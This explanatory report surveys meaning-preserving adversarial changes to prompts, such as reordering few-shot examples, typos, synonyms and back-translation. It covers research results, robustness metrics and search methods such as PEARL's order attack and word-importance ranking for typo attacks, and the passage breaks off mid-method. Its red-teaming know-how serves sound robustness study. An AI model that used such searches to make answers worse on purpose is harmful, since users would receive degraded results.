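# Adversarial changes to prompts that keep their meaning: example order, typos, synonyms and back-translation

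## What does it mean to attack a prompt without changing its meaning?

A large language model's response to a prompt can depend on details that a human reader would pass over, such as a misspelt word, the order of a few examples, or the choice between two synonyms. Researchers alter these details on purpose to see whether the answers change. They do this partly because people make typing errors and phrase the same request in many ways, and partly because a test score that holds for only one wording is weak evidence of what a model can do. The changes also matter for security, because somebody who wants a wrong answer could search for wording that produces it.

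Small changes to a prompt can change the model's input because software first cuts the text into tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and averages about four characters in English. Spelling, capital letters and spaces all affect where the cuts fall, so "red" and "Red" can turn into different tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole text, which is the product of these one-step probabilities. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person are still different sequences of tokens, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that they lead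 to the same continuation.

### The parts of a prompt

The word "prompt" covers everything that goes into the model. It often has three parts. The instruction names the task, and a developer will usually write it once and reuse it for many inputs. Demonstrations, also known as few-shot examples, are worked examples, each an input with its correct output. The query is the particular input that needs an answer. Here is an invented prompt for sentiment classification, the task of telling favourable text from unfavourable:

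> Decide whether the film review is positive or negative. "A warm, funny film": positive. "Two dull hours": negative. "I laughed throughout": positive. "The ending ruined it":

The opening sentence is the instruction, the three labelled reviews are the demonstrations, and the unlabelled review at the end is the query. A model that follows the pattern correctly continues with "negative".

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on dozens of tasks specified purely in text. In what the paper calls in-context learning, the model performs a task from an instruction, some demonstrations or both, "simply by predicting what comes next", while its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. The setting is zero-shot with no demonstrations, one-shot with one, and few-shot with more,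 usually between 10 and 100 for GPT-3. The older method, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights on thousands of examples of a single task. In-context learning avoids that work, but it leaves the prompt as the only specification of the task, which anyone who edits the prompt therefore changes.

The table applies four kinds of edit to the invented prompt.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered demonstrations | warm film, dull hours, laughed throughout | dull hours, laughed throughout, warm film |
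| Typo | Decide whether the film review is positive or negative. | Decide whether the film reveiw is positive or negative. |
| Synonym | Decide whether the film review is positive or negative. | Judge whether the film review is positive or negative. |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | Decide whether the film review is positive or negative. | Determine if the review of the film is positive or negative. |

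The right label for "The ending ruined it" is still "negative" after any of these edits. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use roughly this test in *Brittlebench*. They count a perturbation, meaning any change to a prompt, as preserving meaning if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) also require rewordings to be fluent, because they think a flawed prompt should be expected to do worse. Their definition therefore excludes typos, which *Brittlebench* allows. The looser definition suits this report because it covers all four edits, though the altered prompts in published experiments may not always meet it.

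An attack that keeps a prompt's meaning leaves the task unchanged and tries to make the model answer it worse. Jailbreaks instead try to get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections insert new instructions into its input.

### From spam filters to instructions

The methods are older than large language models. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave the message readable. Spammers misspelt the words that filters looked for and added innocent ones. After 2014, most of the attention went to image classifiers. Attention to text came later, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), because text is discrete and a word can't be changed by an invisible amount, as a pixel can.

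*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rebuilds sixteen existing attacks on text classifiers from common parts. Each attack has a goal (say, any wrong label), constraints (say, the new word must be the same part of speech), a transformation that generates possible edits, and a search method for choosing which edits to try and keep. In the paper's opening example, a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with confidence that rounds to 100%.

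### The attacker's problem

These attacks altered the query. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, took seven of them and aimed them at the instruction. Their formal statement of the problem is

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big[f_\theta([P+\delta,\; x]),\; y\big]$$

Here *P* is the instruction, *x* is a query and *y* is its correct answer. (Zhu and colleagues call the instruction the "prompt" and the query the "sample".) The square brackets inside the function join the instruction and query into one input, and *f* is the model, with weights θ. The loss, 𝓛, measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change δ, within an allowed set 𝒞, that makes the loss summed over every query in the dataset 𝒟 as large as possible. With demonstrations *E*, the input becomes [*P*, *E*, *x*], and the same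 scheme covers reordering if the allowed set consists of the possible orders of *E* (six for three demonstrations).

The attacker has to be restricted to an allowed set of changes, because otherwise it could succeed by replacing the instruction with nonsense. Zhu and colleagues limited one of their typo attacks to 30 single-character edits. In the other, the old and new instructions had to score at least 0.8 for similarity according to a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Both limits are proxies for sameness of meaning, and a proxy can let through an edit that changes the meaning. For example, one of their synonym attacks turned "calculate the answer" into "calculate the address".

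Here the attacker maximises the loss summed over the dataset, whereas in the older problem the attacker maximises the loss on one query. Suppose a shop labels 10,000 reviews a day with a single stored instruction. A misspelling in one review can affect only that review's label, but a misspelling in the instruction is included with all 10,000. If it biases the model towards "positive", or makes it reply with a sentence where the shop's software expects a label, the error can recur across many queries. Because the attacker wants the largest total loss, the best edit need not spoil every answer and may well correct a few.

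Cao and colleagues object that much real use involves no reusable instruction to corrupt. Someone who asks a chatbot for help writing a story about a curious five-year-old gives the task and its details together, and never sends that request again. The dataset-wide version of the problem applies to developers who run a fixed template over many inputs, but fits conversation poorly.

### Error, random testing and deliberate search

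Zhu and colleagues use "adversarial prompt" both for a slip that an ordinary user might make and for wording that an attacker has crafted, and they concede that this stretches the term. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use "adversarial example" more narrowly, for an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. The difference affects how to interpret reported results, because an edit can arise in three different ways.

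People make ordinary errors without first checking their effect on the model. For example, a user might type "reveiw", or a developer who thinks in Korean might write the instruction in Korean and run it through a translator. This requires only the ability to submit text.

A tester who perturbs prompts at random applies edits from a fixed list and measures their effect. Romanou and colleagues added typos, stray spaces, paraphrases and similar changes to standard question sets, then tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on them. This kind of testing requires questions with known answers and ordinary paid access to the model. The tester doesn't use the model's replies to choose the edits.

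A deliberate search uses the model's scores to guide its edits. The searcher tries an edit, keeps it if the score drops, and continues from there. *PromptRobust* needed about 100 passes over the dataset on average to produce one altered prompt, or about 100,000 calls to the model for a dataset of 1,000 queries. Its searches were black-box, meaning they used only the model's outputs. A white-box attacker also has the weights and can calculate which edits look promising. Because of the cost, Zhu and colleagues didn't search against GPT-4 and instead gave it the prompts that had worked on ChatGPT. Reusing prompts against a model other than the one they were searched on is called transfer.

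Who could realistically carry out such a search depends on the part of the prompt. Developers control the instruction and the demonstrations, including their order, while an outsider normally controls only the query. A spammer, or a seller who wants a bad review to pass for a good one, has the motive and access to try typos and synonyms in the query, and could add back-translation with any public translation service. An attack on somebody else's instruction is harder to picture, because the attacker would need permission to edit it and could then simply write a wrong instruction. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that if an attacker has an easier route to the same goal, the formal threat model has probably missed the real security problem.

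So the search over instructions makes more sense as a stress test, and Zhu and colleagues say they aim to simulate mistakes that users might plausibly make. The method fits that purpose imperfectly, because the algorithm searches many possible typos for the most harmful one, while users don't choose their typos. The result is evidence of how bad an innocent-looking mistake can be, but much weaker evidence of how bad such mistakes usually are.

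### Measuring the damage

Take a model that answers 90 of 100 queries correctly and, after a change to the instruction, 60. The absolute drop is 30 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues prefer the performance drop rate, or PDR, the share of the original score that has gone:

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score after the change}}{\text{score before the change}} = 1 - \frac{60}{90} \approx 0.33$$

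PDR puts tasks with different scoring systems, such as classification and translation, on one scale. A negative value means that the change improved the score. But a fall from 15% to 10% gives a PDR of 0.33, even though the model gets only five more answers in a hundred wrong. PDR also doesn't adjust for guessing. On a task with two equally common labels, blind guessing scores 50%, so a model that starts at 90% is doing no better than guessing by the time its PDR reaches 0.44.

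Attack success rate counts individual cases instead of comparing totals. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) defines it as the share of originally correct answers that turn wrong. The paper's method asks a model to write altered queries that will mislead that same model. Suppose that in the example above, 33 of the 90 correct answers turned wrong and 3 of the 10 wrong answers turned right. Accuracy is again 60% and PDR 0.33, but the attack success rate is 33 out of 90, or 0.37. Under the paper's definition, if an altered query differs too much from the original by automatic measures, the original is used instead and the attempt counts as a failure.

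The number of attempts per query matters even more. In that paper, none of the nine kinds of edit succeeded against GPT-3.5 in more than 17% of cases on average, but the success rate was 48% when any one of the nine could succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that "attack success rate" means different things across jailbreak studies and even within them, and the warning applies equally here.

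The remaining choice is whether to measure the average score over a set of equivalent prompts or the worst score. If five wordings of an instruction score 90, 88, 86, 85 and 60, the average is about 82 and the worst case is 60. Cao and colleagues measured both for whole queries. They wrote ten paraphrases of each query and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers against its own, so 50% would mean parity. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, scored as follows:

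| Wording | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 32.23 |
| Average of all eleven | 29.18 |
| Worst for each query | 9.38 |
| Best for each query | 54.86 |

The original wording scored close to the average. Cao and colleagues calculated the 9.38% by picking the worst wording separately for each query and then averaging the results. For example, with two queries and two wordings, the first wording might succeed only on the first query and the second only on the second. Each wording would score 50%, but the worst case by query would be zero. *PromptRobust* looks for one bad instruction to use across an entire dataset, so its worst case is a different quantity.

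A worst case also depends on how many variants are tested, since adding one can lower the minimum score but never raise it. Romanou and colleagues do not search, but they report the largest drop within each group of edits, so their figure is also a worst case, over a small set of edits. An average depends on which edits are sampled and how often. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines average sensitivity over a stated probability distribution of edits, with the worst case as its upper bound. The average is the figure to use for estimating how often ordinary users will get a worse answer, provided that the distribution resembles what users type. It is too optimistic against an opponent who can try many wordings and keep the most damaging one.

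## How much can the order of few-shot examples change the answer?

Reordering the demonstrations keeps every word of a prompt and leaves almost no doubt that it still means the same thing, whereas a synonym or paraphrase always leaves some. A shuffled list of labelled film reviews, for example, gives a reader the same evidence about the task in any order. There are *n*! ways to order *n* demonstrations (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), which is 24 for four demonstrations, 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen.

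### The experiments on GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, drew ten sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They put each set into a prompt in all 24 orders and measured the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. SST-2 has about as many positive sentences as negative ones, so 54.3% is barely better than guessing, while 93.4% was close to the accuracy of the best systems of the time.

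In one test by Zhao and colleagues, reversing the order of a prompt's two examples lowered the model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Accuracy was higher when an unfavourable remark about a Disney sequel came before a favourable one about a quiet independent film. Adding examples didn't reliably help, as accuracy still varied widely with 16 in the prompt.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests on eleven text classification datasets, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two of its successor, GPT-3 (2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The table gives the mean accuracy of the two GPT-3 models on four of the datasets, with the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean.

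| Dataset | Task | GPT-3 2.7B: mean (s.d.) | GPT-3 175B: mean (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive or negative review | 78.0 (10.7) | 93.9 (0.6) |
| AGNews | Topic of a news story | 72.9 (4.8) | 85.1 (1.7) |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentence | 49.1 (2.9) | 71.2 (7.3) |
| CB | Whether one text implies another | 50.4 (0.7) | 75.1 (5.1) |

Order hardly affected the larger model's scores on SST-2. On Subj and CB its scores varied more than the small model's, but only because the small model couldn't do those tasks. A model that scores 49% on a two-way choice in every order is already near chance, so a bad order can't lower its score much. Order sensitivity seems to be greatest on tasks a model can do but not reliably, and for a larger model those are harder tasks. The figures are rough because they mix the effect of order with the effect of different demonstration sets, and because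 the cost of GPT-3 limited Lu and colleagues to two sets and 12 orders for the 175-billion-parameter version.

They also found that a good order for one model can be bad for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter one. They ranked the 24 orders of one demonstration set by accuracy on each model and calculated the rank correlation between models, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the two GPT-3 models was 0.05.

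That correlation of 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the large model's scores on SST-2 differ by only about 0.6 points, and Lu and colleagues tested on 256 queries, then two orders typically differ by one or two queries. Ranking orders that close together produces mostly noise, which wouldn't correlate with any other model's ranking. The pair of GPT-2 models is better evidence that good orders don't carry over between models, because both models' scores varied a lot with order. An attacker who finds a harmful order on a small open model may therefore find that it has no effect on a larger one. Similarly, a developer who has tuned the order of a prompt may have to start again when the model changes.

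### What a bad order does to the predictions

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases in the model's outputs. The model tends to repeat the answer that occurs most often among the demonstrations (majority label bias) and answers from the demonstrations nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). It also tends to output words that were frequent in its training text (common token bias). For example, on DBPedia, which involves sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

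Of these three biases, only recency bias depends on order. Shuffling four demonstrations doesn't change how many of them are positive or how common the word "positive" is on the web. The other two biases still affect how much an order hurts accuracy, because they determine which label the model would favor without recency bias.

To separate the effects, Zhao and colleagues built four-demonstration prompts with different patterns of labels and counted how often the 2.7-billion-parameter model answered "positive" on a balanced set of reviews. When one label outnumbered the other, the predictions generally leaned heavily towards it. When the labels were balanced but two negative demonstrations came last, the model leaned heavily towards "negative". Recency could even outweigh the majority. With three positive demonstrations and a negative one at the end, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative.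 (The paper prints this pattern with only two positives, but describes it as three-quarters positive.)

If half the reviews are positive and the model labels only 10% of all the reviews positive, at least 40% of its answers are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. A score of 54.3% or 51.3% is about what a model would get by giving nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues found that most of the failing orders did produce very unbalanced predictions.

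A model given examples in a bad order may still be able to tell good reviews from bad. For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability the model gave to "positive" for 25 reviews. The probability was too high for almost all of them, so the usual cut-off of 50% labelled many negative reviews positive. Raising the cut-off to 68% gave 94% accuracy with the same prompt, because the model had ranked the reviews roughly correctly. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, works by moving the cut-off. Lu and colleagues' entropy-based method picks orders that produce more balanced predictions.

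The biases also affect answers that don't come from a fixed list. Zhao and colleagues tested factual recall with LAMA, a dataset of unfinished sentences such as "Obama was born in", and put four completed sentences in front of each query. In 50.2% of cases the model repeated one of the four answers it had just seen, although this was correct only 24.7% of the time. In a wider test, over several sets of demonstrations, they compared how often the model repeated each answer with how often it should have done:

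| Position of the demonstration | Excess repetition (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First | 8.5 |
| Second | 8.3 |
| Third | 14.3 |
| Fourth, next to the query | 16.1 |

The model was about twice as likely to wrongly repeat an answer from the end of the list as one from the beginning. But these are one-word answers, and a model can copy a place name much more easily than the solution to a different maths problem.

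Two positive and two negative demonstrations can be arranged in six label patterns, such as positive-positive-negative-negative, and Lu and colleagues found that no pattern did consistently well across models. Recency bias alone doesn't explain this, since it might be expected to make the alternating patterns do best in every model. But a lean towards the last label can also cancel a lean in the other direction. Suppose one model outputs "positive" too readily because of its training text, and another outputs "negative" too readily. Ending the list with two negative demonstrations would bring the first model closer to balance and push the second further from it. The best pattern for one model would then be the worst for the other, even though both have the same recency bias.

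### How large the effect usually is

A range from 54% to 93% is a poor guide to the usual effect of example order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, estimated that effect and compared it with the effect of choosing different examples. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, on classification and on mathematics problems with free-form solutions.

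For each model and dataset they drew ten demonstration sets and applied the same ten permutations to each, which gives a grid of 100 accuracy scores. Let *a* with subscripts *i* and *j* be the accuracy with set *i* in order *j*. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation along each row of the grid, averaged over the rows:

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}\left(a_{i,1},\, a_{i,2},\, \dots,\, a_{i,10}\right)$$

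Selection sensitivity is calculated the same way down the columns, where the order stays fixed and the set of demonstrations changes. Orders can only be compared across sets if every set starts from a standard arrangement, so Li and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by label and then alphabetically before permuting them.

Averaged over all models and datasets, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points of accuracy and selection sensitivity was 2.25. Replacing the demonstrations therefore moved the score only about 14% more than shuffling them did. The difference was 9% for classification and 46% for the free-form problems, where shuffling had less effect.

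The starting arrangement may explain part of this. If each set contains the same number of demonstrations per label, then sorting by label and applying a fixed permutation gives every set the same sequence of labels, so only changing the order alters that sequence. Since recency bias depends on the sequence of labels, the comparison favors order in classification but not in mathematics. Picking demonstrations at random also changes the label balance, so someone who does that would probably find that selection matters more than the 1.09 figure indicates.

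A standard deviation of two points can't be compared directly with Zhao and colleagues' 39-point range, because a range is the gap between the best and worst scores, while a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst of 24 orders averages about 3.9 standard deviations. The 39-point range would then correspond to a standard deviation of about 10 points, close to the 10.7 that Lu and colleagues measured for the same model and dataset. A standard deviation of two points would correspond to a range of about eight points over 24 orders. On a common scale, the older effect is therefore about five times as large as the newer one, rather than the roughly twenty times found by dividing the 39-point range by the two-point standard deviation.

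Even this comparison overstates progress, and the fall can't simply be attributed to better models. Zhao and colleagues' range comes from one striking case, with one small model and one dataset, while Li and colleagues averaged over 15 models and many tasks and used more demonstrations (8 to 28 per prompt).

Some of the effects Li and colleagues found were also much larger than their average. On DBPedia, order sensitivity was 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 8.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta. When Li and colleagues tried 128 orders for each set of examples, Llama averaged 32.6% on this task and reached 64.3% with the best order, so a typical order gave about half the accuracy of the best one. Qwen averaged 77.4% and reached 80.0%.

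GPT-5-nano was among the more sensitive models. Its scores varied more with the order of demonstrations (2.3 points) than with the choice of them (2.0), and most of that variation came from two topic-classification datasets. Its order sensitivity was 6.1 points on DBPedia but only 1.0 on grade-school maths problems. Within some families, the larger models were less sensitive to order. In Qwen2.5, for example, the average fell from 2.2 points for the smallest model to 1.2 for the largest that Li and colleagues tested. But in the Llama 3 family, the largest model had the highest average, almost entirely because of DBPedia and a dataset of news locations.

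Another way to judge the effect is to measure how much a developer gains by searching for a good order. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) does this without listing all *n*! possible orders. It gives every demonstration a numerical score and samples orders in which high-scoring demonstrations tend to come first. It then tests these orders on labelled queries, keeps the best few, adjusts the scores to make similar orders more likely, and repeats. On Qwen2.5-7B, the search improved on an unsearched order by an average of 2.4 to 3.2 points across five classification datasets, depending on the number of demonstrations.

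The gain varied widely between tasks. With 32 demonstrations, it was 7.5 points for telling subjective from objective sentences and 0.5 for film reviews, on which the model already scored almost 92%. An attacker could use the same search to find the worst orders. The losses may not mirror the gains, but they would probably be concentrated in the same tasks.

Li and colleagues found that an order chosen on one maths dataset was no better than a random order on another. This is hardly surprising, because they carried over the permutation and applied it to different problems, listed in alphabetical order. There is no reason to expect that putting the fifth demonstration first, for example, would help on both datasets.

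### From ten demonstrations to a thousand

Models can now take in far longer prompts than GPT-3 could, and developers sometimes include hundreds of demonstrations. Average results suggest that order matters less as the number of demonstrations grows. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, reports that shuffling twelve demonstrations left the model's average lead for the right answer unchanged, because some of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) offset the influence of late examples.

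Averaging over many orders can hide what happens in each one. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, shuffled 20 demonstrations and added them to the prompt one at a time, measuring accuracy each time. They did this for 100 shuffles with each combination of eight models and eight datasets. Average accuracy rose and then flattened after about eight demonstrations, but accuracy in individual shuffles kept jumping up and down all the way to 20. A developer uses one order, so the results for individual shuffles are the relevant ones. However, these were older models with at most 13 billion parameters.

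In classification, order matters less when the list of demonstrations is much longer. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, counted how many predictions changed when they shuffled the demonstrations. On all five of their classification datasets, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. Counting changed predictions is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, because two orders can have equal accuracy and still get different queries wrong. A plausible reason order matters less is that random orders of a long list resemble one another. Each label turns up near the beginning, in the middle and near the end, whereas in a list of four a single swap can change which label comes last.

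Grouping demonstrations by label can greatly reduce accuracy when there are many of them. Bertsch and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 2 adapted for long prompts on Clinic-150, a dataset of digital-assistant requests with 151 labels. Grouping made hardly any difference with few demonstrations, because most labels had one example or none, but it cut accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 demonstrations. They think the model benefits from processing each demonstration together with others that have different labels, and that it can do so effectively only when those are nearby in the prompt.

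A longer list of examples made a random shuffle safer but made sorting the examples by category more dangerous. It is easy to sort them this way by accident, for instance by copying them from a spreadsheet that is already sorted by category.

On reasoning tasks, order may matter more as demonstrations are added. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations that each included a question, a worked solution (a "chain of thought", or CoT) and an answer. They tested up to 128 demonstrations in five random orders and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the orders. On classification tasks, it stayed low as the number of demonstrations grew, consistent with the results of Bertsch and colleagues. On mathematics and on questions about detective novels, it increased, both for an ordinary model and for one trained to reason at length before answering.

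Their explanation is that a model picks up a procedure from worked solutions, so that the sequence matters as it does in a textbook, while in classification it mostly looks up similar cases. A repeat of the experiment with newly sampled demonstrations supports the increase less clearly than the paper suggests:

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
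| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

The columns give the number of demonstrations (the longest lists had 128 for number theory and 90 for geometry), and the entries are standard deviations in percentage points. Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise. Each estimate also comes from only five orders. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so even the difference between 0.83 and 1.58 could be chance. The results do show that order effects on these tasks don't fade with more demonstrations as they do in classification, but it is less certain whether they grow.

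Chung and colleagues also built good and bad orders on purpose. They used a separate model to turn each demonstration into a point in space, with similar demonstrations close together, and then looked for a path through all the points to set the order. The path for the good order turned as gently as possible, while the path for the bad order turned sharply at each step but still kept neighbours fairly close. With 16 geometry demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.37% with the good order and 72.65% with the bad one.

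A gap of almost eight points between two orders of the same correct, worked examples is large for a model of that strength. However, the effect of order doesn't consistently grow with more demonstrations. With 128 demonstrations, the model's gap on the same task was 0.6 points. For the much smaller Qwen3-14B, the gap grew from 0.2 points with 16 demonstrations to 2.5 with 128.

### Reordering as an attack

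Most of these experiments used a single order for every query. An attacker who can choose a new order for each query can do far more harm, and Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, measured how much. They considered a malicious user who rearranges demonstrations to make a model answer badly. A provider would find this hard to detect because the text contains nothing unusual. They tested the attack on Llama-3-8B with 100 queries from each of two tasks that call for free-form answers, a dialogue task and a set of "why" questions about short stories. Each prompt contained two to six demonstrations.

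They scored each answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording matches a reference answer in the same sequence. For query *i*, let μ be the average score over all orders and ω the score under the attacker's order. The attack succeeds if the score falls below the average by at least a chosen fraction δ, and the attack success rate is the share of queries for which it does:

$$\text{ASR}(\delta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\mu_i - \omega_i}{\mu_i} \ge \delta\right]$$

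The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and |*D*| is the number of queries.

In an invented example, a query has three demonstrations, and their six possible orders score 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20. The average is 0.45. An attacker who tries all six will pick the last, for a relative loss of (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.45, or about 56%. With δ at 50%, this counts as a success. If the lowest score were 0.25 instead, the average would be 0.46 and the loss 45%, so the attack would fail. The other five orders affect the result only through the average, so the query can count as successfully attacked even if all five give usable answers.

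Chen and colleagues searched for harmful orders in two ways. The exhaustive search tries every order and keeps the one with the lowest score. With δ at 50%, it succeeded on more than half of the queries in one task and more than 80% in the other. The learned search trains a second, smaller neural network to propose orders that raise Llama's loss. Once trained, the network proposes an order for each new query without trying them all, and it succeeded almost as often as the exhaustive search.

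These rates are much higher than Li and colleagues' results would suggest, mainly because six demonstrations give 720 attempts per query. If any one order had a 5% chance of halving the score, independently of the others, the chance that at least one order would do so is about 10% with two demonstrations (two orders), 26% with three (six orders) and 71% with four (24 orders). With six demonstrations, it is practically certain. Real orders aren't independent, but the success rate would still rise with the number of demonstrations, even if the model became no more sensitive to any single reordering.

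Chen and colleagues found the same growth in a broader test on four tasks, with a Llama-3-8B model that they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way. They developed the learned search to train models against it, and this model was their baseline. The worst score again uses the worst order for each query separately.

| Demonstrations | Possible orders | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 |
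| 3 | 6 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| 16 | about 2 × 10¹³ | 66.9 | 21.3 |
| 64 | about 10⁸⁹ | 68.1 | 20.6 |

Adding demonstrations, up to about eight, raised the average score but lowered the worst one. Beyond eight, the worst score levelled off, but the search could not try all 10¹³ orders, so the true minimum for the longer lists may well be lower than the one it found. Choosing the order separately for each query can raise or lower the average. With four demonstrations, using the best order for each query gave an average of 82.9. Someone who has to fix an order before seeing the queries can't choose the best or worst order for each one.

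A "why" question has many good answers, and ROUGE-L can give a low score to a correct one that is worded differently from the reference. Some of the successful attacks may therefore have changed only the wording of Llama's answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't have this problem, and the damage there was smaller but still considerable. With four demonstrations, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, averaged 61.3% and fell to 38.0% in the worst case.

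The method would be hard to use as a practical attack. The exhaustive search finds the lowest-scoring order by comparing every output with the reference answer, so the attacker must already have the right answer. The learned search also requires the reference answer, because its network takes it as an input along with the prompt. Training the network requires white-box access too, because it sends gradients back through the target model. As with the instruction, anyone who could reorder the demonstrations in other people's prompts could more easily write a wrong label into one of them.

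## How do typos change a model's answer?

Unlike reordering, a typo changes a word itself and usually also changes how it is split into tokens. The program that does the splitting, the tokenizer, works from a fixed list of tokens that often includes common words whole. For example, "probable" can be a single token. Jain, Day and Can (2026) point out in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* that it can also be built from "prob" and "able" if both are on the list. The tokenizer normally picks the single token. The misspelling "probablr" isn't on the list, so the tokenizer has to build it from shorter pieces, perhaps "prob", "ab" and "lr", depending on the tokenizer. Training text contains "probable" many times but hardly ever contains that sequence of pieces.

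A typo might make a model's answer worse because it produces an unfamiliar token sequence, or because the changed letters carry less information or point to another word.

### Token boundaries or letters?

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of token boundaries by splitting a prompt into different tokens without changing its characters. With a set probability, they replaced each token with a random choice from all the sequences of shorter tokens in the model's vocabulary that spell the same text. They call this retokenization. For comparison, they also made prompts with typos by doubling a letter or replacing it with one next to it on the keyboard.

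The main model tested, OLMo-2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, can largely read text whose tokens are split in unusual ways. In one test, the model read a passage with its tokens re-split, followed by the same passage split normally, and was scored on how well it predicted the second copy. Seeing the re-split copy first lowered its average surprise per token from about 2.5 nats to 0.06, which means the typical probability it gave the correct next token rose from about 8% to 94%.

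Re-splitting still caused failures on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in which the model must write a function that passes hidden tests. The model failed more often on re-split prompts than on prompts with typos, which seems odd because a typo changes both the letters and where the text is split.

Jain and colleagues infer that a substantial part of the effect of typos comes from the changed text, because otherwise prompts with typos and prompts with unaltered text randomly re-split into tokens would have given more similar results. That may be right about the variety of answers, their main interest, but it is hard to apply to the harm typos do to performance. If altered letters simply added to the damage from new token boundaries, the prompts with typos should have done worse than the re-split ones, but they did better. A likelier reason for the gap is that re-splitting changes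 the tokens more. A typo breaks one word into a few pieces, while a random re-split can split a long word almost into single letters, and the re-split prompts had the most tokens of any in the study.

The experiment shows that new token boundaries can produce wrong answers even when every letter is intact. To find what share of a typo's harm comes from segmentation, a further experiment would have to re-split each correctly spelt word into about as many pieces as its misspelling produces, then compare the effects of the re-split word and the misspelling.

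### Finding the word to misspell

Most typos don't change the answer, so an attacker needs a way to find the few that do. Later attacks followed the pattern of two methods from 2018: DeepWordBug, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues), and the one in *TextBugger*. Both were built to attack text classifiers and can work using only the classifier's outputs.

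The search begins by ranking the words. In a simple version, the attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the original label falls:

$$I(w_i) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } w_i)$$

Here *x* is the text, *y* is its original label and *I* is the importance of the word *w* in position *i*. For an example with invented numbers, suppose a classifier gives "The ending ruined it" a 95% probability of being negative.

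| Word deleted | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ending | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| ruined | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| it | 0.93 | 0.02 |

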